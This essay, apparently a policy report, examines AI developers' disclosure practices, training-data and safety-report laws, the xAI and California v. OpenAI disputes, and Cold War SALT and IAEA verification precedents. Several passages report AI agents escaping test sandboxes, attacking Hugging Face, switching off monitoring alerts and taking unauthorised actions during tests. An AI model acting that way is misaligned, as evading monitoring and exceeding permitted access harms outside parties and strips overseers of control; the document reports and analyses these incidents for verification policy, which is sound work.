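The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, works similarly. Companies that follow its safety chapter give the AI Office their framework and a report on each covered model. They must publish summaries of these only if needed to assess or reduce the largest risks, and they can remove sensitive material. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the European baseline is uneven even among the five companies.

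### How to comply and say little

California's law on training data, AB 2013, shows how little a company may need to reveal. Since January 2026 anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind it. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists 12 required items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
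- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or processed it, and why
- when the developer collected it
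- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

On paper, this goes well beyond what companies used to disclose, but Goodwin found that OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the listed items without identifying any dataset. Both named broad categories: public information, data from partners, data from users or human evaluators, and synthetic data. OpenAI disclosed that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain, which would be true of almost any large collection of text from the internet.

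Even the item that requires a number may not help much. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on between 1 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, and outsiders somehow know that the model has a trillion parameters. The rule of thumb for training compute would put the run between 6 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The law allows a range this wide, but outsiders couldn't tell from it which side of SB 53's threshold the model is on.

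Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the disclosures vague and likens them to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. Orr mainly objects that the law doesn't require developers to explain how and why they chose their data. For instance, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers select pages.

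Summaries are also hard to verify. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can memorise a text without readily repeating it, so failure to produce a passage doesn't prove that the passage was absent from the training data. An auditor with access to the model may be able to test whether it learned from a given document. Showing that the developer has left nothing out is much harder, because the auditor would have to know which missing documents to test for.

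Shen and colleagues describe several levels of access that would allow better checks. At one level, an outsider submits a document and learns only whether the training data contains it. This might help a verification body check for a particular file, but the body would still need some way to know that the developer had searched the real dataset.

### xAI's challenge

xAI has gone to court over AB 2013. It sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. In substance, xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property.

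California replies that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it requires developers to disclose facts that help people choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers say xAI hasn't identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish, while xAI says even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect.

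California has the stronger argument so far, at least on secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published summaries by mid-January without naming a dataset, and xAI has posted an equally broad one during its lawsuit. xAI's complaint about vagueness seems stronger. At the appeal hearing, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and the phrase "high-level summary" doesn't make that limit clear.

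A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI on 4 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and the courts will still have to decide whether it is constitutional.

An observer shouldn't treat the lawsuit as a sign that xAI is hiding a violation, because a company that objects in court gives its reasons in public, where its opponents can test them. If xAI won, other developers might also withdraw their summaries, but this would be very little evidence that they were hiding violations, since the law would no longer require them to publish the summaries.

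### Which promises could an outsider say were broken?

| Promise or duty | What an outsider can check | What remains open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Whether one appears at least every six months | What Anthropic may redact |
| OpenAI's findings under its framework | Whether they come out with a release | Which releases count as frontier models, and how much detail is enough |
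| SB 53 transparency report | Whether it appears by the release date and covers every item | How full a summary must be |
| SB 53 framework changes | Whether the new text and a justification are online | Which changes are material |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Nothing | Which schedule is reasonable |
| EU training-data summary | Whether it exists | What is sufficiently detailed |
| AB 2013 summary | Whether it addresses all 12 items | What counts as high-level |

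Outsiders can usually check whether a document exists and when it appeared, and whether and when the dated steps in the White House Accord were taken. They can seldom say that a document contains too little. Even a small lapse is recognisable when a promise includes a number. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy had ended, and it then lengthened the interval to six months. A three-day delay would not have clearly broken a promise of "periodic" testing. But the tests were internal, so the public learned of the delay only because Anthropic admitted it.

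Loose wording can also make it unclear whether a developer has kept a commitment. In early 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of not following its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rejected the group's reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Observers can't put much weight on a possible breach when the commitment is unclear.

For a cap on training compute, these disclosures are less useful than the table suggests, because none of the public promises or duties in it covers the compute used in a training run. A developer can therefore withhold that figure from the public indefinitely without departing from anything it has declared. The AI Office's right to ask for the figure is the nearest thing to a baseline, but outsiders cannot know whether the office has asked or what answer it received.

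Where a developer's promises lack detail, its past disclosures can fill in some of what to expect. If a company's last four system cards all gave the score on the same hacking test, with the same description of how staff ran it, anyone can see that a fifth without the score departs from past practice, even though the company never promised to include it. Making this comparison requires someone to keep copies of the old system cards and record each item they disclosed.

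## What have departures from stated practice turned out to mean?

Since early 2025, most leading AI developers have at some point withheld something they had promised to publish or used to share. None of these departures can have hidden a treaty violation, because no binding agreement limited the developers' work. But they show other reasons why companies withhold more, and in several cases enough has since come out to compare what people suspected at the time with what happened.

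### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most capable model so far, but didn't publish a model card (Google's name for a system card) with it. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the Biden White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page card. Fortune reported that a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was fully available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". The first card didn't mention outside testing, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI,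 the campaign group behind a later complaint. Google added a mention of external testers on 28 April without naming them, and a longer report appeared in late June.

Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. Google had labelled the March version experimental and the April version a preview, though PauseAI considers them essentially the same model. If a company has to publish a full report only for a final version, it can let the public use the model for months without publishing one. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers objected to this in an open letter and asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model.

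The letter accused Google of a "failure to honour" its international commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling them, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google said it had given AISI the model only after releasing it. Both statements can be true, but anyone who heard only the first would probably assume that AISI had tested the model before its release.

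None of this coverage mentions a dangerous test result that Google had withheld. An observer who took the missing card as a sign of one would have been wrong, as far as anyone knows. The observer could instead have asked why the card was late, who had tested the model and when, and would have learned something that Google hadn't put in any of its documents.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it did not publish a technical report, as Stanford HAI points out, though it had published a long one for Llama 3 the year before. Fortune (2025) described the Llama 4 model card as about as brief and limited in detail as Google's.

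In January 2026 Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" its benchmark results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests. A full technical report would normally explain how a company ran its tests, so Meta may have had a reason not to publish one. But nobody has shown that this is why the report is missing, and a team rushing to release a disappointing model might have skipped it anyway.

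Whether OpenAI departed from its stated practice in April 2025 depends on whose definition of a frontier model the observer uses. OpenAI said that it wouldn't publish a safety report for a new model, GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI's promise covers only frontier models, so by its own definition it didn't break that promise. But the Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, compares a new model with those in wide use for at least a year, and GPT-4.1 would probably have counted as a frontier model by that rule.

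### A number and a set of weights

The clearest example of a developer ceasing to disclose information comes from AI21 Labs. In 2024 it told the transparency index team that it had trained its flagship model with 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, using between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It also estimated carbon emissions of 2 to 300 tonnes. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures. Wan and colleagues record the change in a footnote but give no reason for it.

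An agreement capping training compute would need the figure AI21 had stopped publishing, so an alert observer might well have worried when it disappeared. But even if AI21's next model had used ten times as much compute as the old figure, the total would have been 6 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 cap used in earlier examples. AI21 also remained the third most open company in the index. It had been unusual in publishing the figure, and OpenAI, Google and most of the others already withheld theirs.

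When AI21 withdrew its compute and energy figures together, it removed one of the few ways outsiders could test them. The two figures imply about 2 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^11 operations per joule, which outsiders could compare with the known efficiency of AI chips. If a company misreported one of the figures, the ratio might look wrong.

Alibaba's flagship Qwen4-Max is harder to classify. Bloomberg reported that the company launched it in November 2026 without releasing the weights. This departs from Alibaba's practice with many other Qwen models, but it is normal for the Max models, since Alibaba also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. Either way, the usual commercial reasons for keeping weights closed would explain the decision.

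### Anthropic and the British testers

A developer can also depart from its usual practice in the access it gives one particular audience, which is closer to what a verification body would face. Anthropic had shared models with the UK institute before launch more than once. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called this a rare move for one early model, but the practice became more regular. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported voluntary work with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In April 2026, the institute published a test of a preview of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted model. The preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer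 network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, though comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not announce this, and the public found out about a week later from the Financial Times, whose report is summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute, according to people familiar with it. Anthropic has given no public reason.

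The reports differ on how unusual this was. TNW repeats the Financial Times's statement that it was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That can't be right if Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was a first for Anthropic's models, which could be true even if Google had done the same earlier. An observer who relied on the broader claim would overestimate how exceptional Anthropic's behaviour was.

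British officials suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear that only Washington would get to review frontier models. Some evidence supports this. In June the American government had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called the decision "just the start of what is to come".

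But Washington can't have been blocking all foreign testing. OpenAI had let the same British institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release only days earlier, and the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that same week, after months of talks. So either any political pressure applied only to the newest Mythos model or to Anthropic, or Anthropic made a choice that OpenAI didn't.

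A more suspicious explanation is that Anthropic wanted to avoid another embarrassing result, after the institute's testers caught agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the lab in August. But Anthropic let American testers examine the model, and in the same week it published its own review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. A company trying to hide bad behaviour by its models would be unlikely to do either. American testing may not fully replace British testing, though. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI.

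Politics looks to me-too observers like the obvious cause, but the evidence is thin, and Anthropic could settle the question with a short explanation.

An unannounced change by Anthropic in June was much easier to clear up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had quietly downgraded certain requests to its most capable model because of national security concerns. Two days after the release, the company responded to criticism by saying that the model would tell users when this happened. Users could notice the effect and complain in large numbers, whereas a foreign government institute has to rely on goodwill or newspaper reporting.

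### California and OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI comes closest to a case of non-cooperation, because the state had the legal power to request what it says OpenAI withheld. The suit doesn't accuse OpenAI of failing to report the July attack on Hugging Face under the state's AI law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California office that receives incident reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

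OpenAI disclosed the attack without being required to, but only after Hugging Face had. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that Hugging Face announced a breach by an unidentified AI agent on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. If so, it wasn't withholding information when it stayed silent during the attack. The California Attorney General argues that not knowing is no excuse, because OpenAI had ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents were escaping from their test environment.

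The stronger allegations about disclosure concern OpenAI's later conduct. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public of only 27. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. It says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and provided only some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents.

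OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The statement, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), doesn't explain the gap between 27 and 80.

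No court has ruled on the allegations, and the gap could have innocent explanations. OpenAI might still be investigating some incidents, or might publish only the serious ones. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, so its lawyers have reason to be careful about every document. They might answer a subpoena as narrowly as they could even if the missing incidents were trivial.

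OpenAI has also published bad news. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A company trying to hide that it had lost control of its AI agents would be unlikely to disclose this.

Still, the public picture that summer was too favorable, and outsiders helped correct it. In September, Fortune (2026) described researchers who had traced OpenAI's agents through public records on other websites. The agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they had exchanged more than 100 messages about a problem in cancer statistics. They had also requested one page on Vanderbilt University's site tens of thousands of times, which left their queries and one user's access key in a publicly readable log.

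Whatever OpenAI's reasons, its incomplete disclosure in this case coincided with a problem larger than the public knew. An observer who treated the thin public account as a reason to look further would have been right, but would have needed the server logs to find the incidents, because the gaps in the account didn't show where to look.

### Why they did it

Developers gave a reason for only a few of these departures, so most of the explanations in the table are inferences.

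| Explanation | Where it seems to fit | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Google's late card, Meta's missing report | Google took three months to publish a longer report |
| Competition | AI21's compute figure, Qwen4-Max's weights | AI21 had already published the figure for one model |
| Legal exposure | OpenAI's narrow answers to California | The narrow answers became part of a new lawsuit |
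| Politics | Anthropic and the UK institute | OpenAI gave the same institute a new model days earlier |
| A narrow reading of the promise | GPT-4.1, Google's "experimental" release | The reading may be sincere |
| Concealment of a problem | OpenAI's unpublished incidents, possibly Llama 4 | OpenAI volunteered other bad news, and nobody has linked Meta's missing report to its test results |

Several explanations can apply to one case. Google may have rushed Gemini's release because of competition, then defended the missing model card by pointing to the release's "experimental" label. A verification body wouldn't need to separate these explanations completely. It would mainly need to know whether a developer was concealing a problem and whether that problem was relevant to the agreement. Exaggerated benchmark scores, for example, would embarrass Meta but wouldn't violate a cap on training compute.

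The explanations also came slowly. Google's card was only three weeks late, but the timing of the British tests took five months to become public, and LeCun's account of Llama 4 came about nine months after the release. The 2,000-chip hall in the earlier example could complete a forbidden training run in less than five months, so an inspector who waited for the press to explain a departure could easily find out too late. AI21 still hasn't publicly explained its missing figure, and Anthropic hasn't publicly explained its decision about Mythos 5.1.

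### How common are false alarms?

Individual cases don't show how often companies depart from their stated practice, because journalists write about missing model cards and not about those published on time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and co-authors, is the most systematic attempt to score companies against their promises. It scored 16 companies on how far their public behaviour showed that they were keeping the eight commitments companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17%.

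These scores measure how often companies fail to show that they have kept a promise, not how often they break one. A company could guard its weights very well and still score zero if it published nothing about how. For weight security, companies failed to show this 11 times in 16, or 69%. If companies keeping an AI agreement were silent equally often, their silence would have a likelihood ratio of at most 16 ÷ 11, or about 1.45, and would raise a 5% suspicion of violation to no more than 7.1%.

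A high disclosure score can also give false reassurance. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had shown the most about how it kept its commitments, yet California sued it in 2026 for misleading the public about safety. California may lose, but it is undisputed that OpenAI didn't notice an attack by hundreds of agents, and nobody could have predicted that from its disclosure score.

The evidence for 2026 is less systematic. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* includes a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many developers are quietly weakening their safety commitments. Such changes make departures harder to count, because a company can't break a promise it has already withdrawn. A year with few departures might mean only that companies had promised less.

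By a rough count, four of the five Frontier Model Forum members that the transparency index scored (Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Amazon) made at least one of the departures described above between March 2025 and September 2026, if GPT-4.1 counts. If 80% of compliant developers depart from stated practice somewhere over 18 months, learning that a particular developer has done so has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25. This is very weak evidence, enough to raise a 5% suspicion to at most 6.2%.

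Checking for a single, well-defined item, such as a safety report, should produce fewer false alarms. If we add GPT-4.1 to the six releases that OpenAI listed in its 2025 framework, the company missed one safety report in seven, or 14%, which is close to the 10% assumed in the earlier worked example. But seven releases are so few that the true rate could be as high as about 52%, and OpenAI chose which releases to list. If GPT-4.1 doesn't count as a frontier model, OpenAI missed none of the six reports, but the true rate could still be as high as 39%. So nobody can yet say whether a missing safety report from a compliant developer is rare or fairly common.

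These figures cover only one half of the likelihood ratio. They give some idea of how often developers depart from their stated practice when they aren't violating an AI agreement, since none existed, but not of how often violators would. A violator might have to withhold several kinds of information to hide a forbidden training run, which would make departures common. Or it might take great care to publish every report on time because it knew people were watching, which would make departures rarer among violators than among honest companies.

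Even the half we can estimate might change under an agreement. Google faced few consequences for its late model card beyond some bad press and a letter from lawmakers. If a late report could trigger an inspection, a compliant company would presumably put more staff on it and ask for an extension before the deadline. False alarms would then be rarer, and the remaining departures would deserve more attention than any of these cases did.

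## Has departure from normal practice worked as a signal before?

The United States and the Soviet Union judged each other's departures from normal practice for most of the 1970s, though nobody has yet had to judge an AI developer's departure under a binding agreement. In May 1972 the two countries signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each country checked the other from outside with satellites and other "national technical means", and neither let in the other's inspectors.

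A large enough sheet can hide work from a satellite, so both SALT I agreements banned deliberate concealment that impedes verification. But builders also cover their work for ordinary reasons, such as keeping out snow, so the negotiators exempted existing practices. Under Article V of the Interim Agreement, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), the ban "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

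The exception made each side's habits in 1972 a baseline. It exempted covers that crews had always used, but not new kinds of cover. A new cover didn't automatically break the agreement, because the other side still had to argue that it was deliberate concealment and that it impeded verification. A departure from old practice was therefore grounds for a question, though it could have an innocent explanation.

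### Three disputes about concealment

The State Department described how this worked in a July 1979 report, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The United States had observed Soviet concealment of weapons work both before and after the agreements, and saw it increase substantially in 1974. The concealment did not prevent the United States from verifying compliance, but American officials worried that it would if it kept growing. They raised their concern with the Soviets, and in early 1975 American analysts concluded that the concealment no longer appeared to be expanding.

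The dates make it doubtful that the American complaint stopped the growth in Soviet concealment. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, testified that compliance issues first came up in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US-Soviet body for such questions, at a special session in early 1975. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper for 5 March, described four compliance issues as recently raised. Unless Washington had already complained through its back channel to Moscow, the growth may have stopped before a complaint could have had much effect. The analysts also found only that concealment had stopped growing, so whatever the Soviet Union had added in 1974 may have stayed in place.

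In early 1977 the United States noticed a large net over a missile silo that Soviet crews were converting at a test range. The Interim Agreement allowed a silo's dimensions to grow by no more than 10–15% during modernisation. A silo that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume. American officials argued that a net could hide such changes from satellites. The Soviet side replied that the agreement didn't apply to this activity, but it later removed the net. The State Department doesn't report that anything illegal was underneath.

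The third dispute was about American behaviour. From 1962 to 1972, crews working on Minuteman missile silos put up shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather. In 1973 they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four to nine times as large. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any given time, only about 1% of the American force. But each stayed covered for ten days to four weeks, so the crews could have covered about 50 to 440 silos in a year.

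The Soviet Union complained that the shelters could be deliberate concealment. The United States answered that it used them only for protection from the weather, and in early 1977 it decided to cut their size by almost half. The smaller shelters were still about twice as large as the biggest of the earlier ones, and the Soviet Union said they still impeded verification. In November 1978 it added that the shelters made it harder to tell Minuteman II missiles, which carried one warhead, from Minuteman IIIs, which carried several. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides agreed in the SALT II treaty, signed the next month, that neither would cover its silos with shelters that impede verification.

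In all three disputes the complaint followed a change. The United States had watched Soviet concealment for years but objected when it grew, and the State Department records no Soviet complaint about the smaller shelters. If the American account is true, the largest of these changes was a false alarm, because the crews only wanted better protection from the weather. But a shelter for keeping out snow looks the same from above as one for hiding a different missile, and Graybeal called this the only real and legitimate concern that the Soviet Union raised.

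### Asking in private

The two governments discussed these questions in private, under commission rules that kept the proceedings confidential unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, thought this confidentiality contributed substantially to the commission's success. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, including the word "cheating", but did not take well to it "out in the street".

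The State Department's report covers other disputes that also began with a visible change.

| What changed | What the other side suspected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet silos of a new design appeared at launch sites in 1973 | Extra missile launchers | The US accepted in early 1977 that they were launch-control centres |
| A Soviet air-defence radar seemed to track ballistic missiles in 1973–74 | An upgrade to missile defence | The activity stopped shortly after the US raised it |
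| A new Soviet radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula in October 1975 | A new missile-defence test range | The Soviet side said the range already existed in 1972, and both agreed on how to establish new ones |
| The US began building a radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, in 1973 | A missile-defence radar in a forbidden place | The US explained its purpose and believed the concern was gone |

None of these disputes ended with proof that either country had broken the agreements. The Americans took more than three years to resolve the silo question, relying on further intelligence as well as the Soviet explanation. The radar case is harder to interpret, since the Soviet side may have stopped either because the complaint had exposed a forbidden test or because it had finished a permitted one.

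Graybeal knew of only one clear Soviet violation. When a submarine with replacement missiles began sea trials, the Soviet Union had four months to finish dismantling the older launchers being replaced. It missed the deadline for 41 launchers, and admitted this before the United States could raise it. Graybeal thought even this broke only the detailed procedures, since the old launchers were no longer usable. The case gives some support for using numbers and dates in an AI agreement, because neither government had to argue about what was normal.

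We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from this record, because it leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Some of the complaints may also have been insincere. According to Buchheim, the Soviet side insisted on roughly equal numbers of topics, and would find something to raise if its own activities got too much attention. It questioned the status of 177 obsolete American launchers, some of which the government had sold, and Graybeal suspected that one purpose was to "keep the scorecard even". A rival state's complaint about an AI developer would need the same scrutiny as the developer's behaviour.

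### Who could see the baseline?

Each side could use the other's normal practice as a baseline because it had its own record of that practice and did not have to ask for one. Silos also do not move, and the methods for building and repairing them changed slowly enough that a larger shelter stood out.

Anyone can keep old system cards, so outsiders have a comparable record of what AI developers publish. There is no record of what developers show international inspectors, because there have been no such inspectors. Satellites can photograph a new data centre or power line, but they can't show that a data hall has switched from serving customers to training a new model. The baseline is also less stable, because what developers publish can change a good deal from year to year.

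An AI agreement that copied the SALT exception for current practices would also protect a great deal of secrecy. None of the leading developers publishes its training compute, and the exception would let them continue to withhold it. The exception was tolerable in 1972 because satellites could already count silos despite the practices it exempted. An AI agreement would first have to require disclosure of the information its verification body needs, and could then treat the remaining practices as a baseline.

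The United States was also more open than the Soviet Union. Graybeal pointed out that Soviet officials could check the 177 old launchers by satellite, by looking up county records of the sales, or by driving out and walking up to them. American officials had no such freedom in the Soviet Union. AI has a similar imbalance. Lawsuits, journalists and staff who talk to journalists make changes at OpenAI or Anthropic fairly visible, while a military laboratory could change its practice without anyone outside knowing. Judging both kinds of developer by visible departures from normal practice would tend to flag the more open one, regardless of which was cheating.

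### The critics' case

Critics thought the American government was too lenient with the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) argues that legal debate over each incident distracted from what the incidents revealed about Soviet intentions. On this view, Moscow saw any ambiguity as something to exploit, and its small lapses suggested that it would take a little more whenever the Americans paid less attention.

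Heritage's examples included about 150 new silos from 1973, which reportedly had the cylindrical shape, blow-away doors and suspension equipment of missile silos. Heritage agreed that the Soviet Union was unlikely to risk installing 150 illegal missiles where satellites would find them. But it worried that crews could convert the silos later with little warning, and the State Department's conclusion that they were "currently" launch-control centres didn't rule that out.

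Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, went further and wrote that the evidence of repeated and flagrant Soviet violations was incontrovertible. Graybeal told the senators that Laird had exaggerated the facts.

I find the critics most persuasive on the Soviet concealment of 1974. The agreement probably allowed it, since by the State Department's own account it didn't prevent verification. But the United States considered the problem solved once the concealment stopped increasing. If the higher level then became normal, the Soviet Union had gained some secrecy without penalty.

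Any defence of the government also has a limit. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* opens a chapter on the commission with a remark by the reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The clause could catch concealment that was new and visible, but was no help with a secret site that no satellite had photographed. An AI agreement would have the same trouble with an unknown data centre.

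Secrecy also caused problems at home. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that the public heard specific charges of cheating but only general assurances in reply. Senator John Glenn feared that a president who had worked hard to win public support for a treaty would be slow to report that the other side was breaking it. Graybeal disagreed because he thought an unanswered question would fester and undermine the agreement.

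### Encrypted missile tests

Private consultation worked much less well for test data. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground, and each side listened to the other's. Heritage reports a charge that the Soviet Union had encrypted the telemetry of its SS-20 missile, in breach of Article V. American analysts later decoded the signals and came to believe that the missile had carried about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel instead, it could have reached another continent.

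If that is right, the encryption hid an important fact, because the SALT limits applied to intercontinental missiles and the SS-20 was supposedly intermediate-range. But deploying a missile that could be modified isn't a violation, and the State Department believed the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20 to replace older, shorter-range missiles.

Telemetry became more important under SALT II, which limited the launch weight and payload weight of missiles. A satellite photograph of a silo can't show either. The negotiators agreed that each side could encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification, but they didn't list which measurements had to stay readable.

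Graybeal thought the vagueness was smart because a precise list would have let the Soviet Union design around it and revealed what American intelligence could collect. He also warned that discussing telemetry in the commission could become a "slippery slope", with each answer giving away a little more.

The Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from its newer missiles, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused it of violating SALT II. Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed. The Americans wouldn't say, because the answer would have exposed their methods. The treaty's vague wording allowed the United States to complain, but it also left the Soviet Union with a reasonable-sounding reply.

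The commission was in a poor position to help by then. Everard finds that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful dialogue harder. The United States also never ratified SALT II. The START treaty of 1991 banned encryption of missile telemetry, with limited exceptions, and required each side to hand over recordings of its tests. Under START, encrypting telemetry outside those exceptions was a breach, and nobody had to prove that it impeded verification.

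For AI, the closest parallel is probably an inspector who reads a model's reasoning traces or a data centre's chip logs. If the developer began to omit some of these records, the inspector might have to reveal which ones they had used to look for cheating. The missile observers had a fairly steady baseline, since they could compare a new missile's signals with those of earlier tests. But reasoning traces can change between models because the developer trained the new one differently, so an inspector would first have to work out whether the developer had withheld anything.

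### How nuclear inspectors define an anomaly

Other agreements define in their rules what counts as abnormal instead of relying on past practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines an anomaly as "an unusual observable condition" that might result from diversion of nuclear material or misuse of safeguarded items. The term also covers problems that restrict the agency's ability to draw a conclusion about a state.

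The list of examples includes "a significant departure from the agreed recording and reporting system", restrictions on access that the agency has a right to, and unreported changes to a plant's design that matter for safeguards. A state can therefore cause a possible anomaly by ceasing to report as it agreed to, even if no material is missing.

Under the definition, the condition "might" result from diversion, and the agency must take several steps before accusing anyone. If a plant's records don't match its reports, inspectors call this a discrepancy and look for an innocent cause. If they can't resolve it, they assess whether it is serious enough to be a possible anomaly. If the state's explanations and routine inspections don't give the agency enough information, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover additional places or records.

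The agency's board decides separately whether a state is non-compliant. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that refusal to cooperate can itself be non-compliance, and that the board doesn't need definite proof of diversion. But the board can't simply assume that an unknown purpose is a forbidden one. Carlson thinks the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and that the agency must first seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. The board has made six findings of non-compliance, the first against Iraq in 1991. Some states that obstructed inspectors turned out to be hiding weapons programmes.

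The IAEA can observe its baseline because states must supply it. Under the standard agreement, a state reports all its nuclear material at the start, then reports any inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. At some fuel plants, operators also enter data in a secure electronic mailbox every day, and inspectors can arrive at short notice on a random date to check the entries against what is at the plant. These duties stay the same unless the parties change them, so a late or missing report is easy to recognise.

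Regulators in California and the EU have small pieces of such a system for AI, but no international body receives regular reports from all the frontier developers. An AI agreement could create the baseline by requiring these reports. The baseline then wouldn't depend on what the industry normally discloses, which is a considerable advantage because that varies so much.

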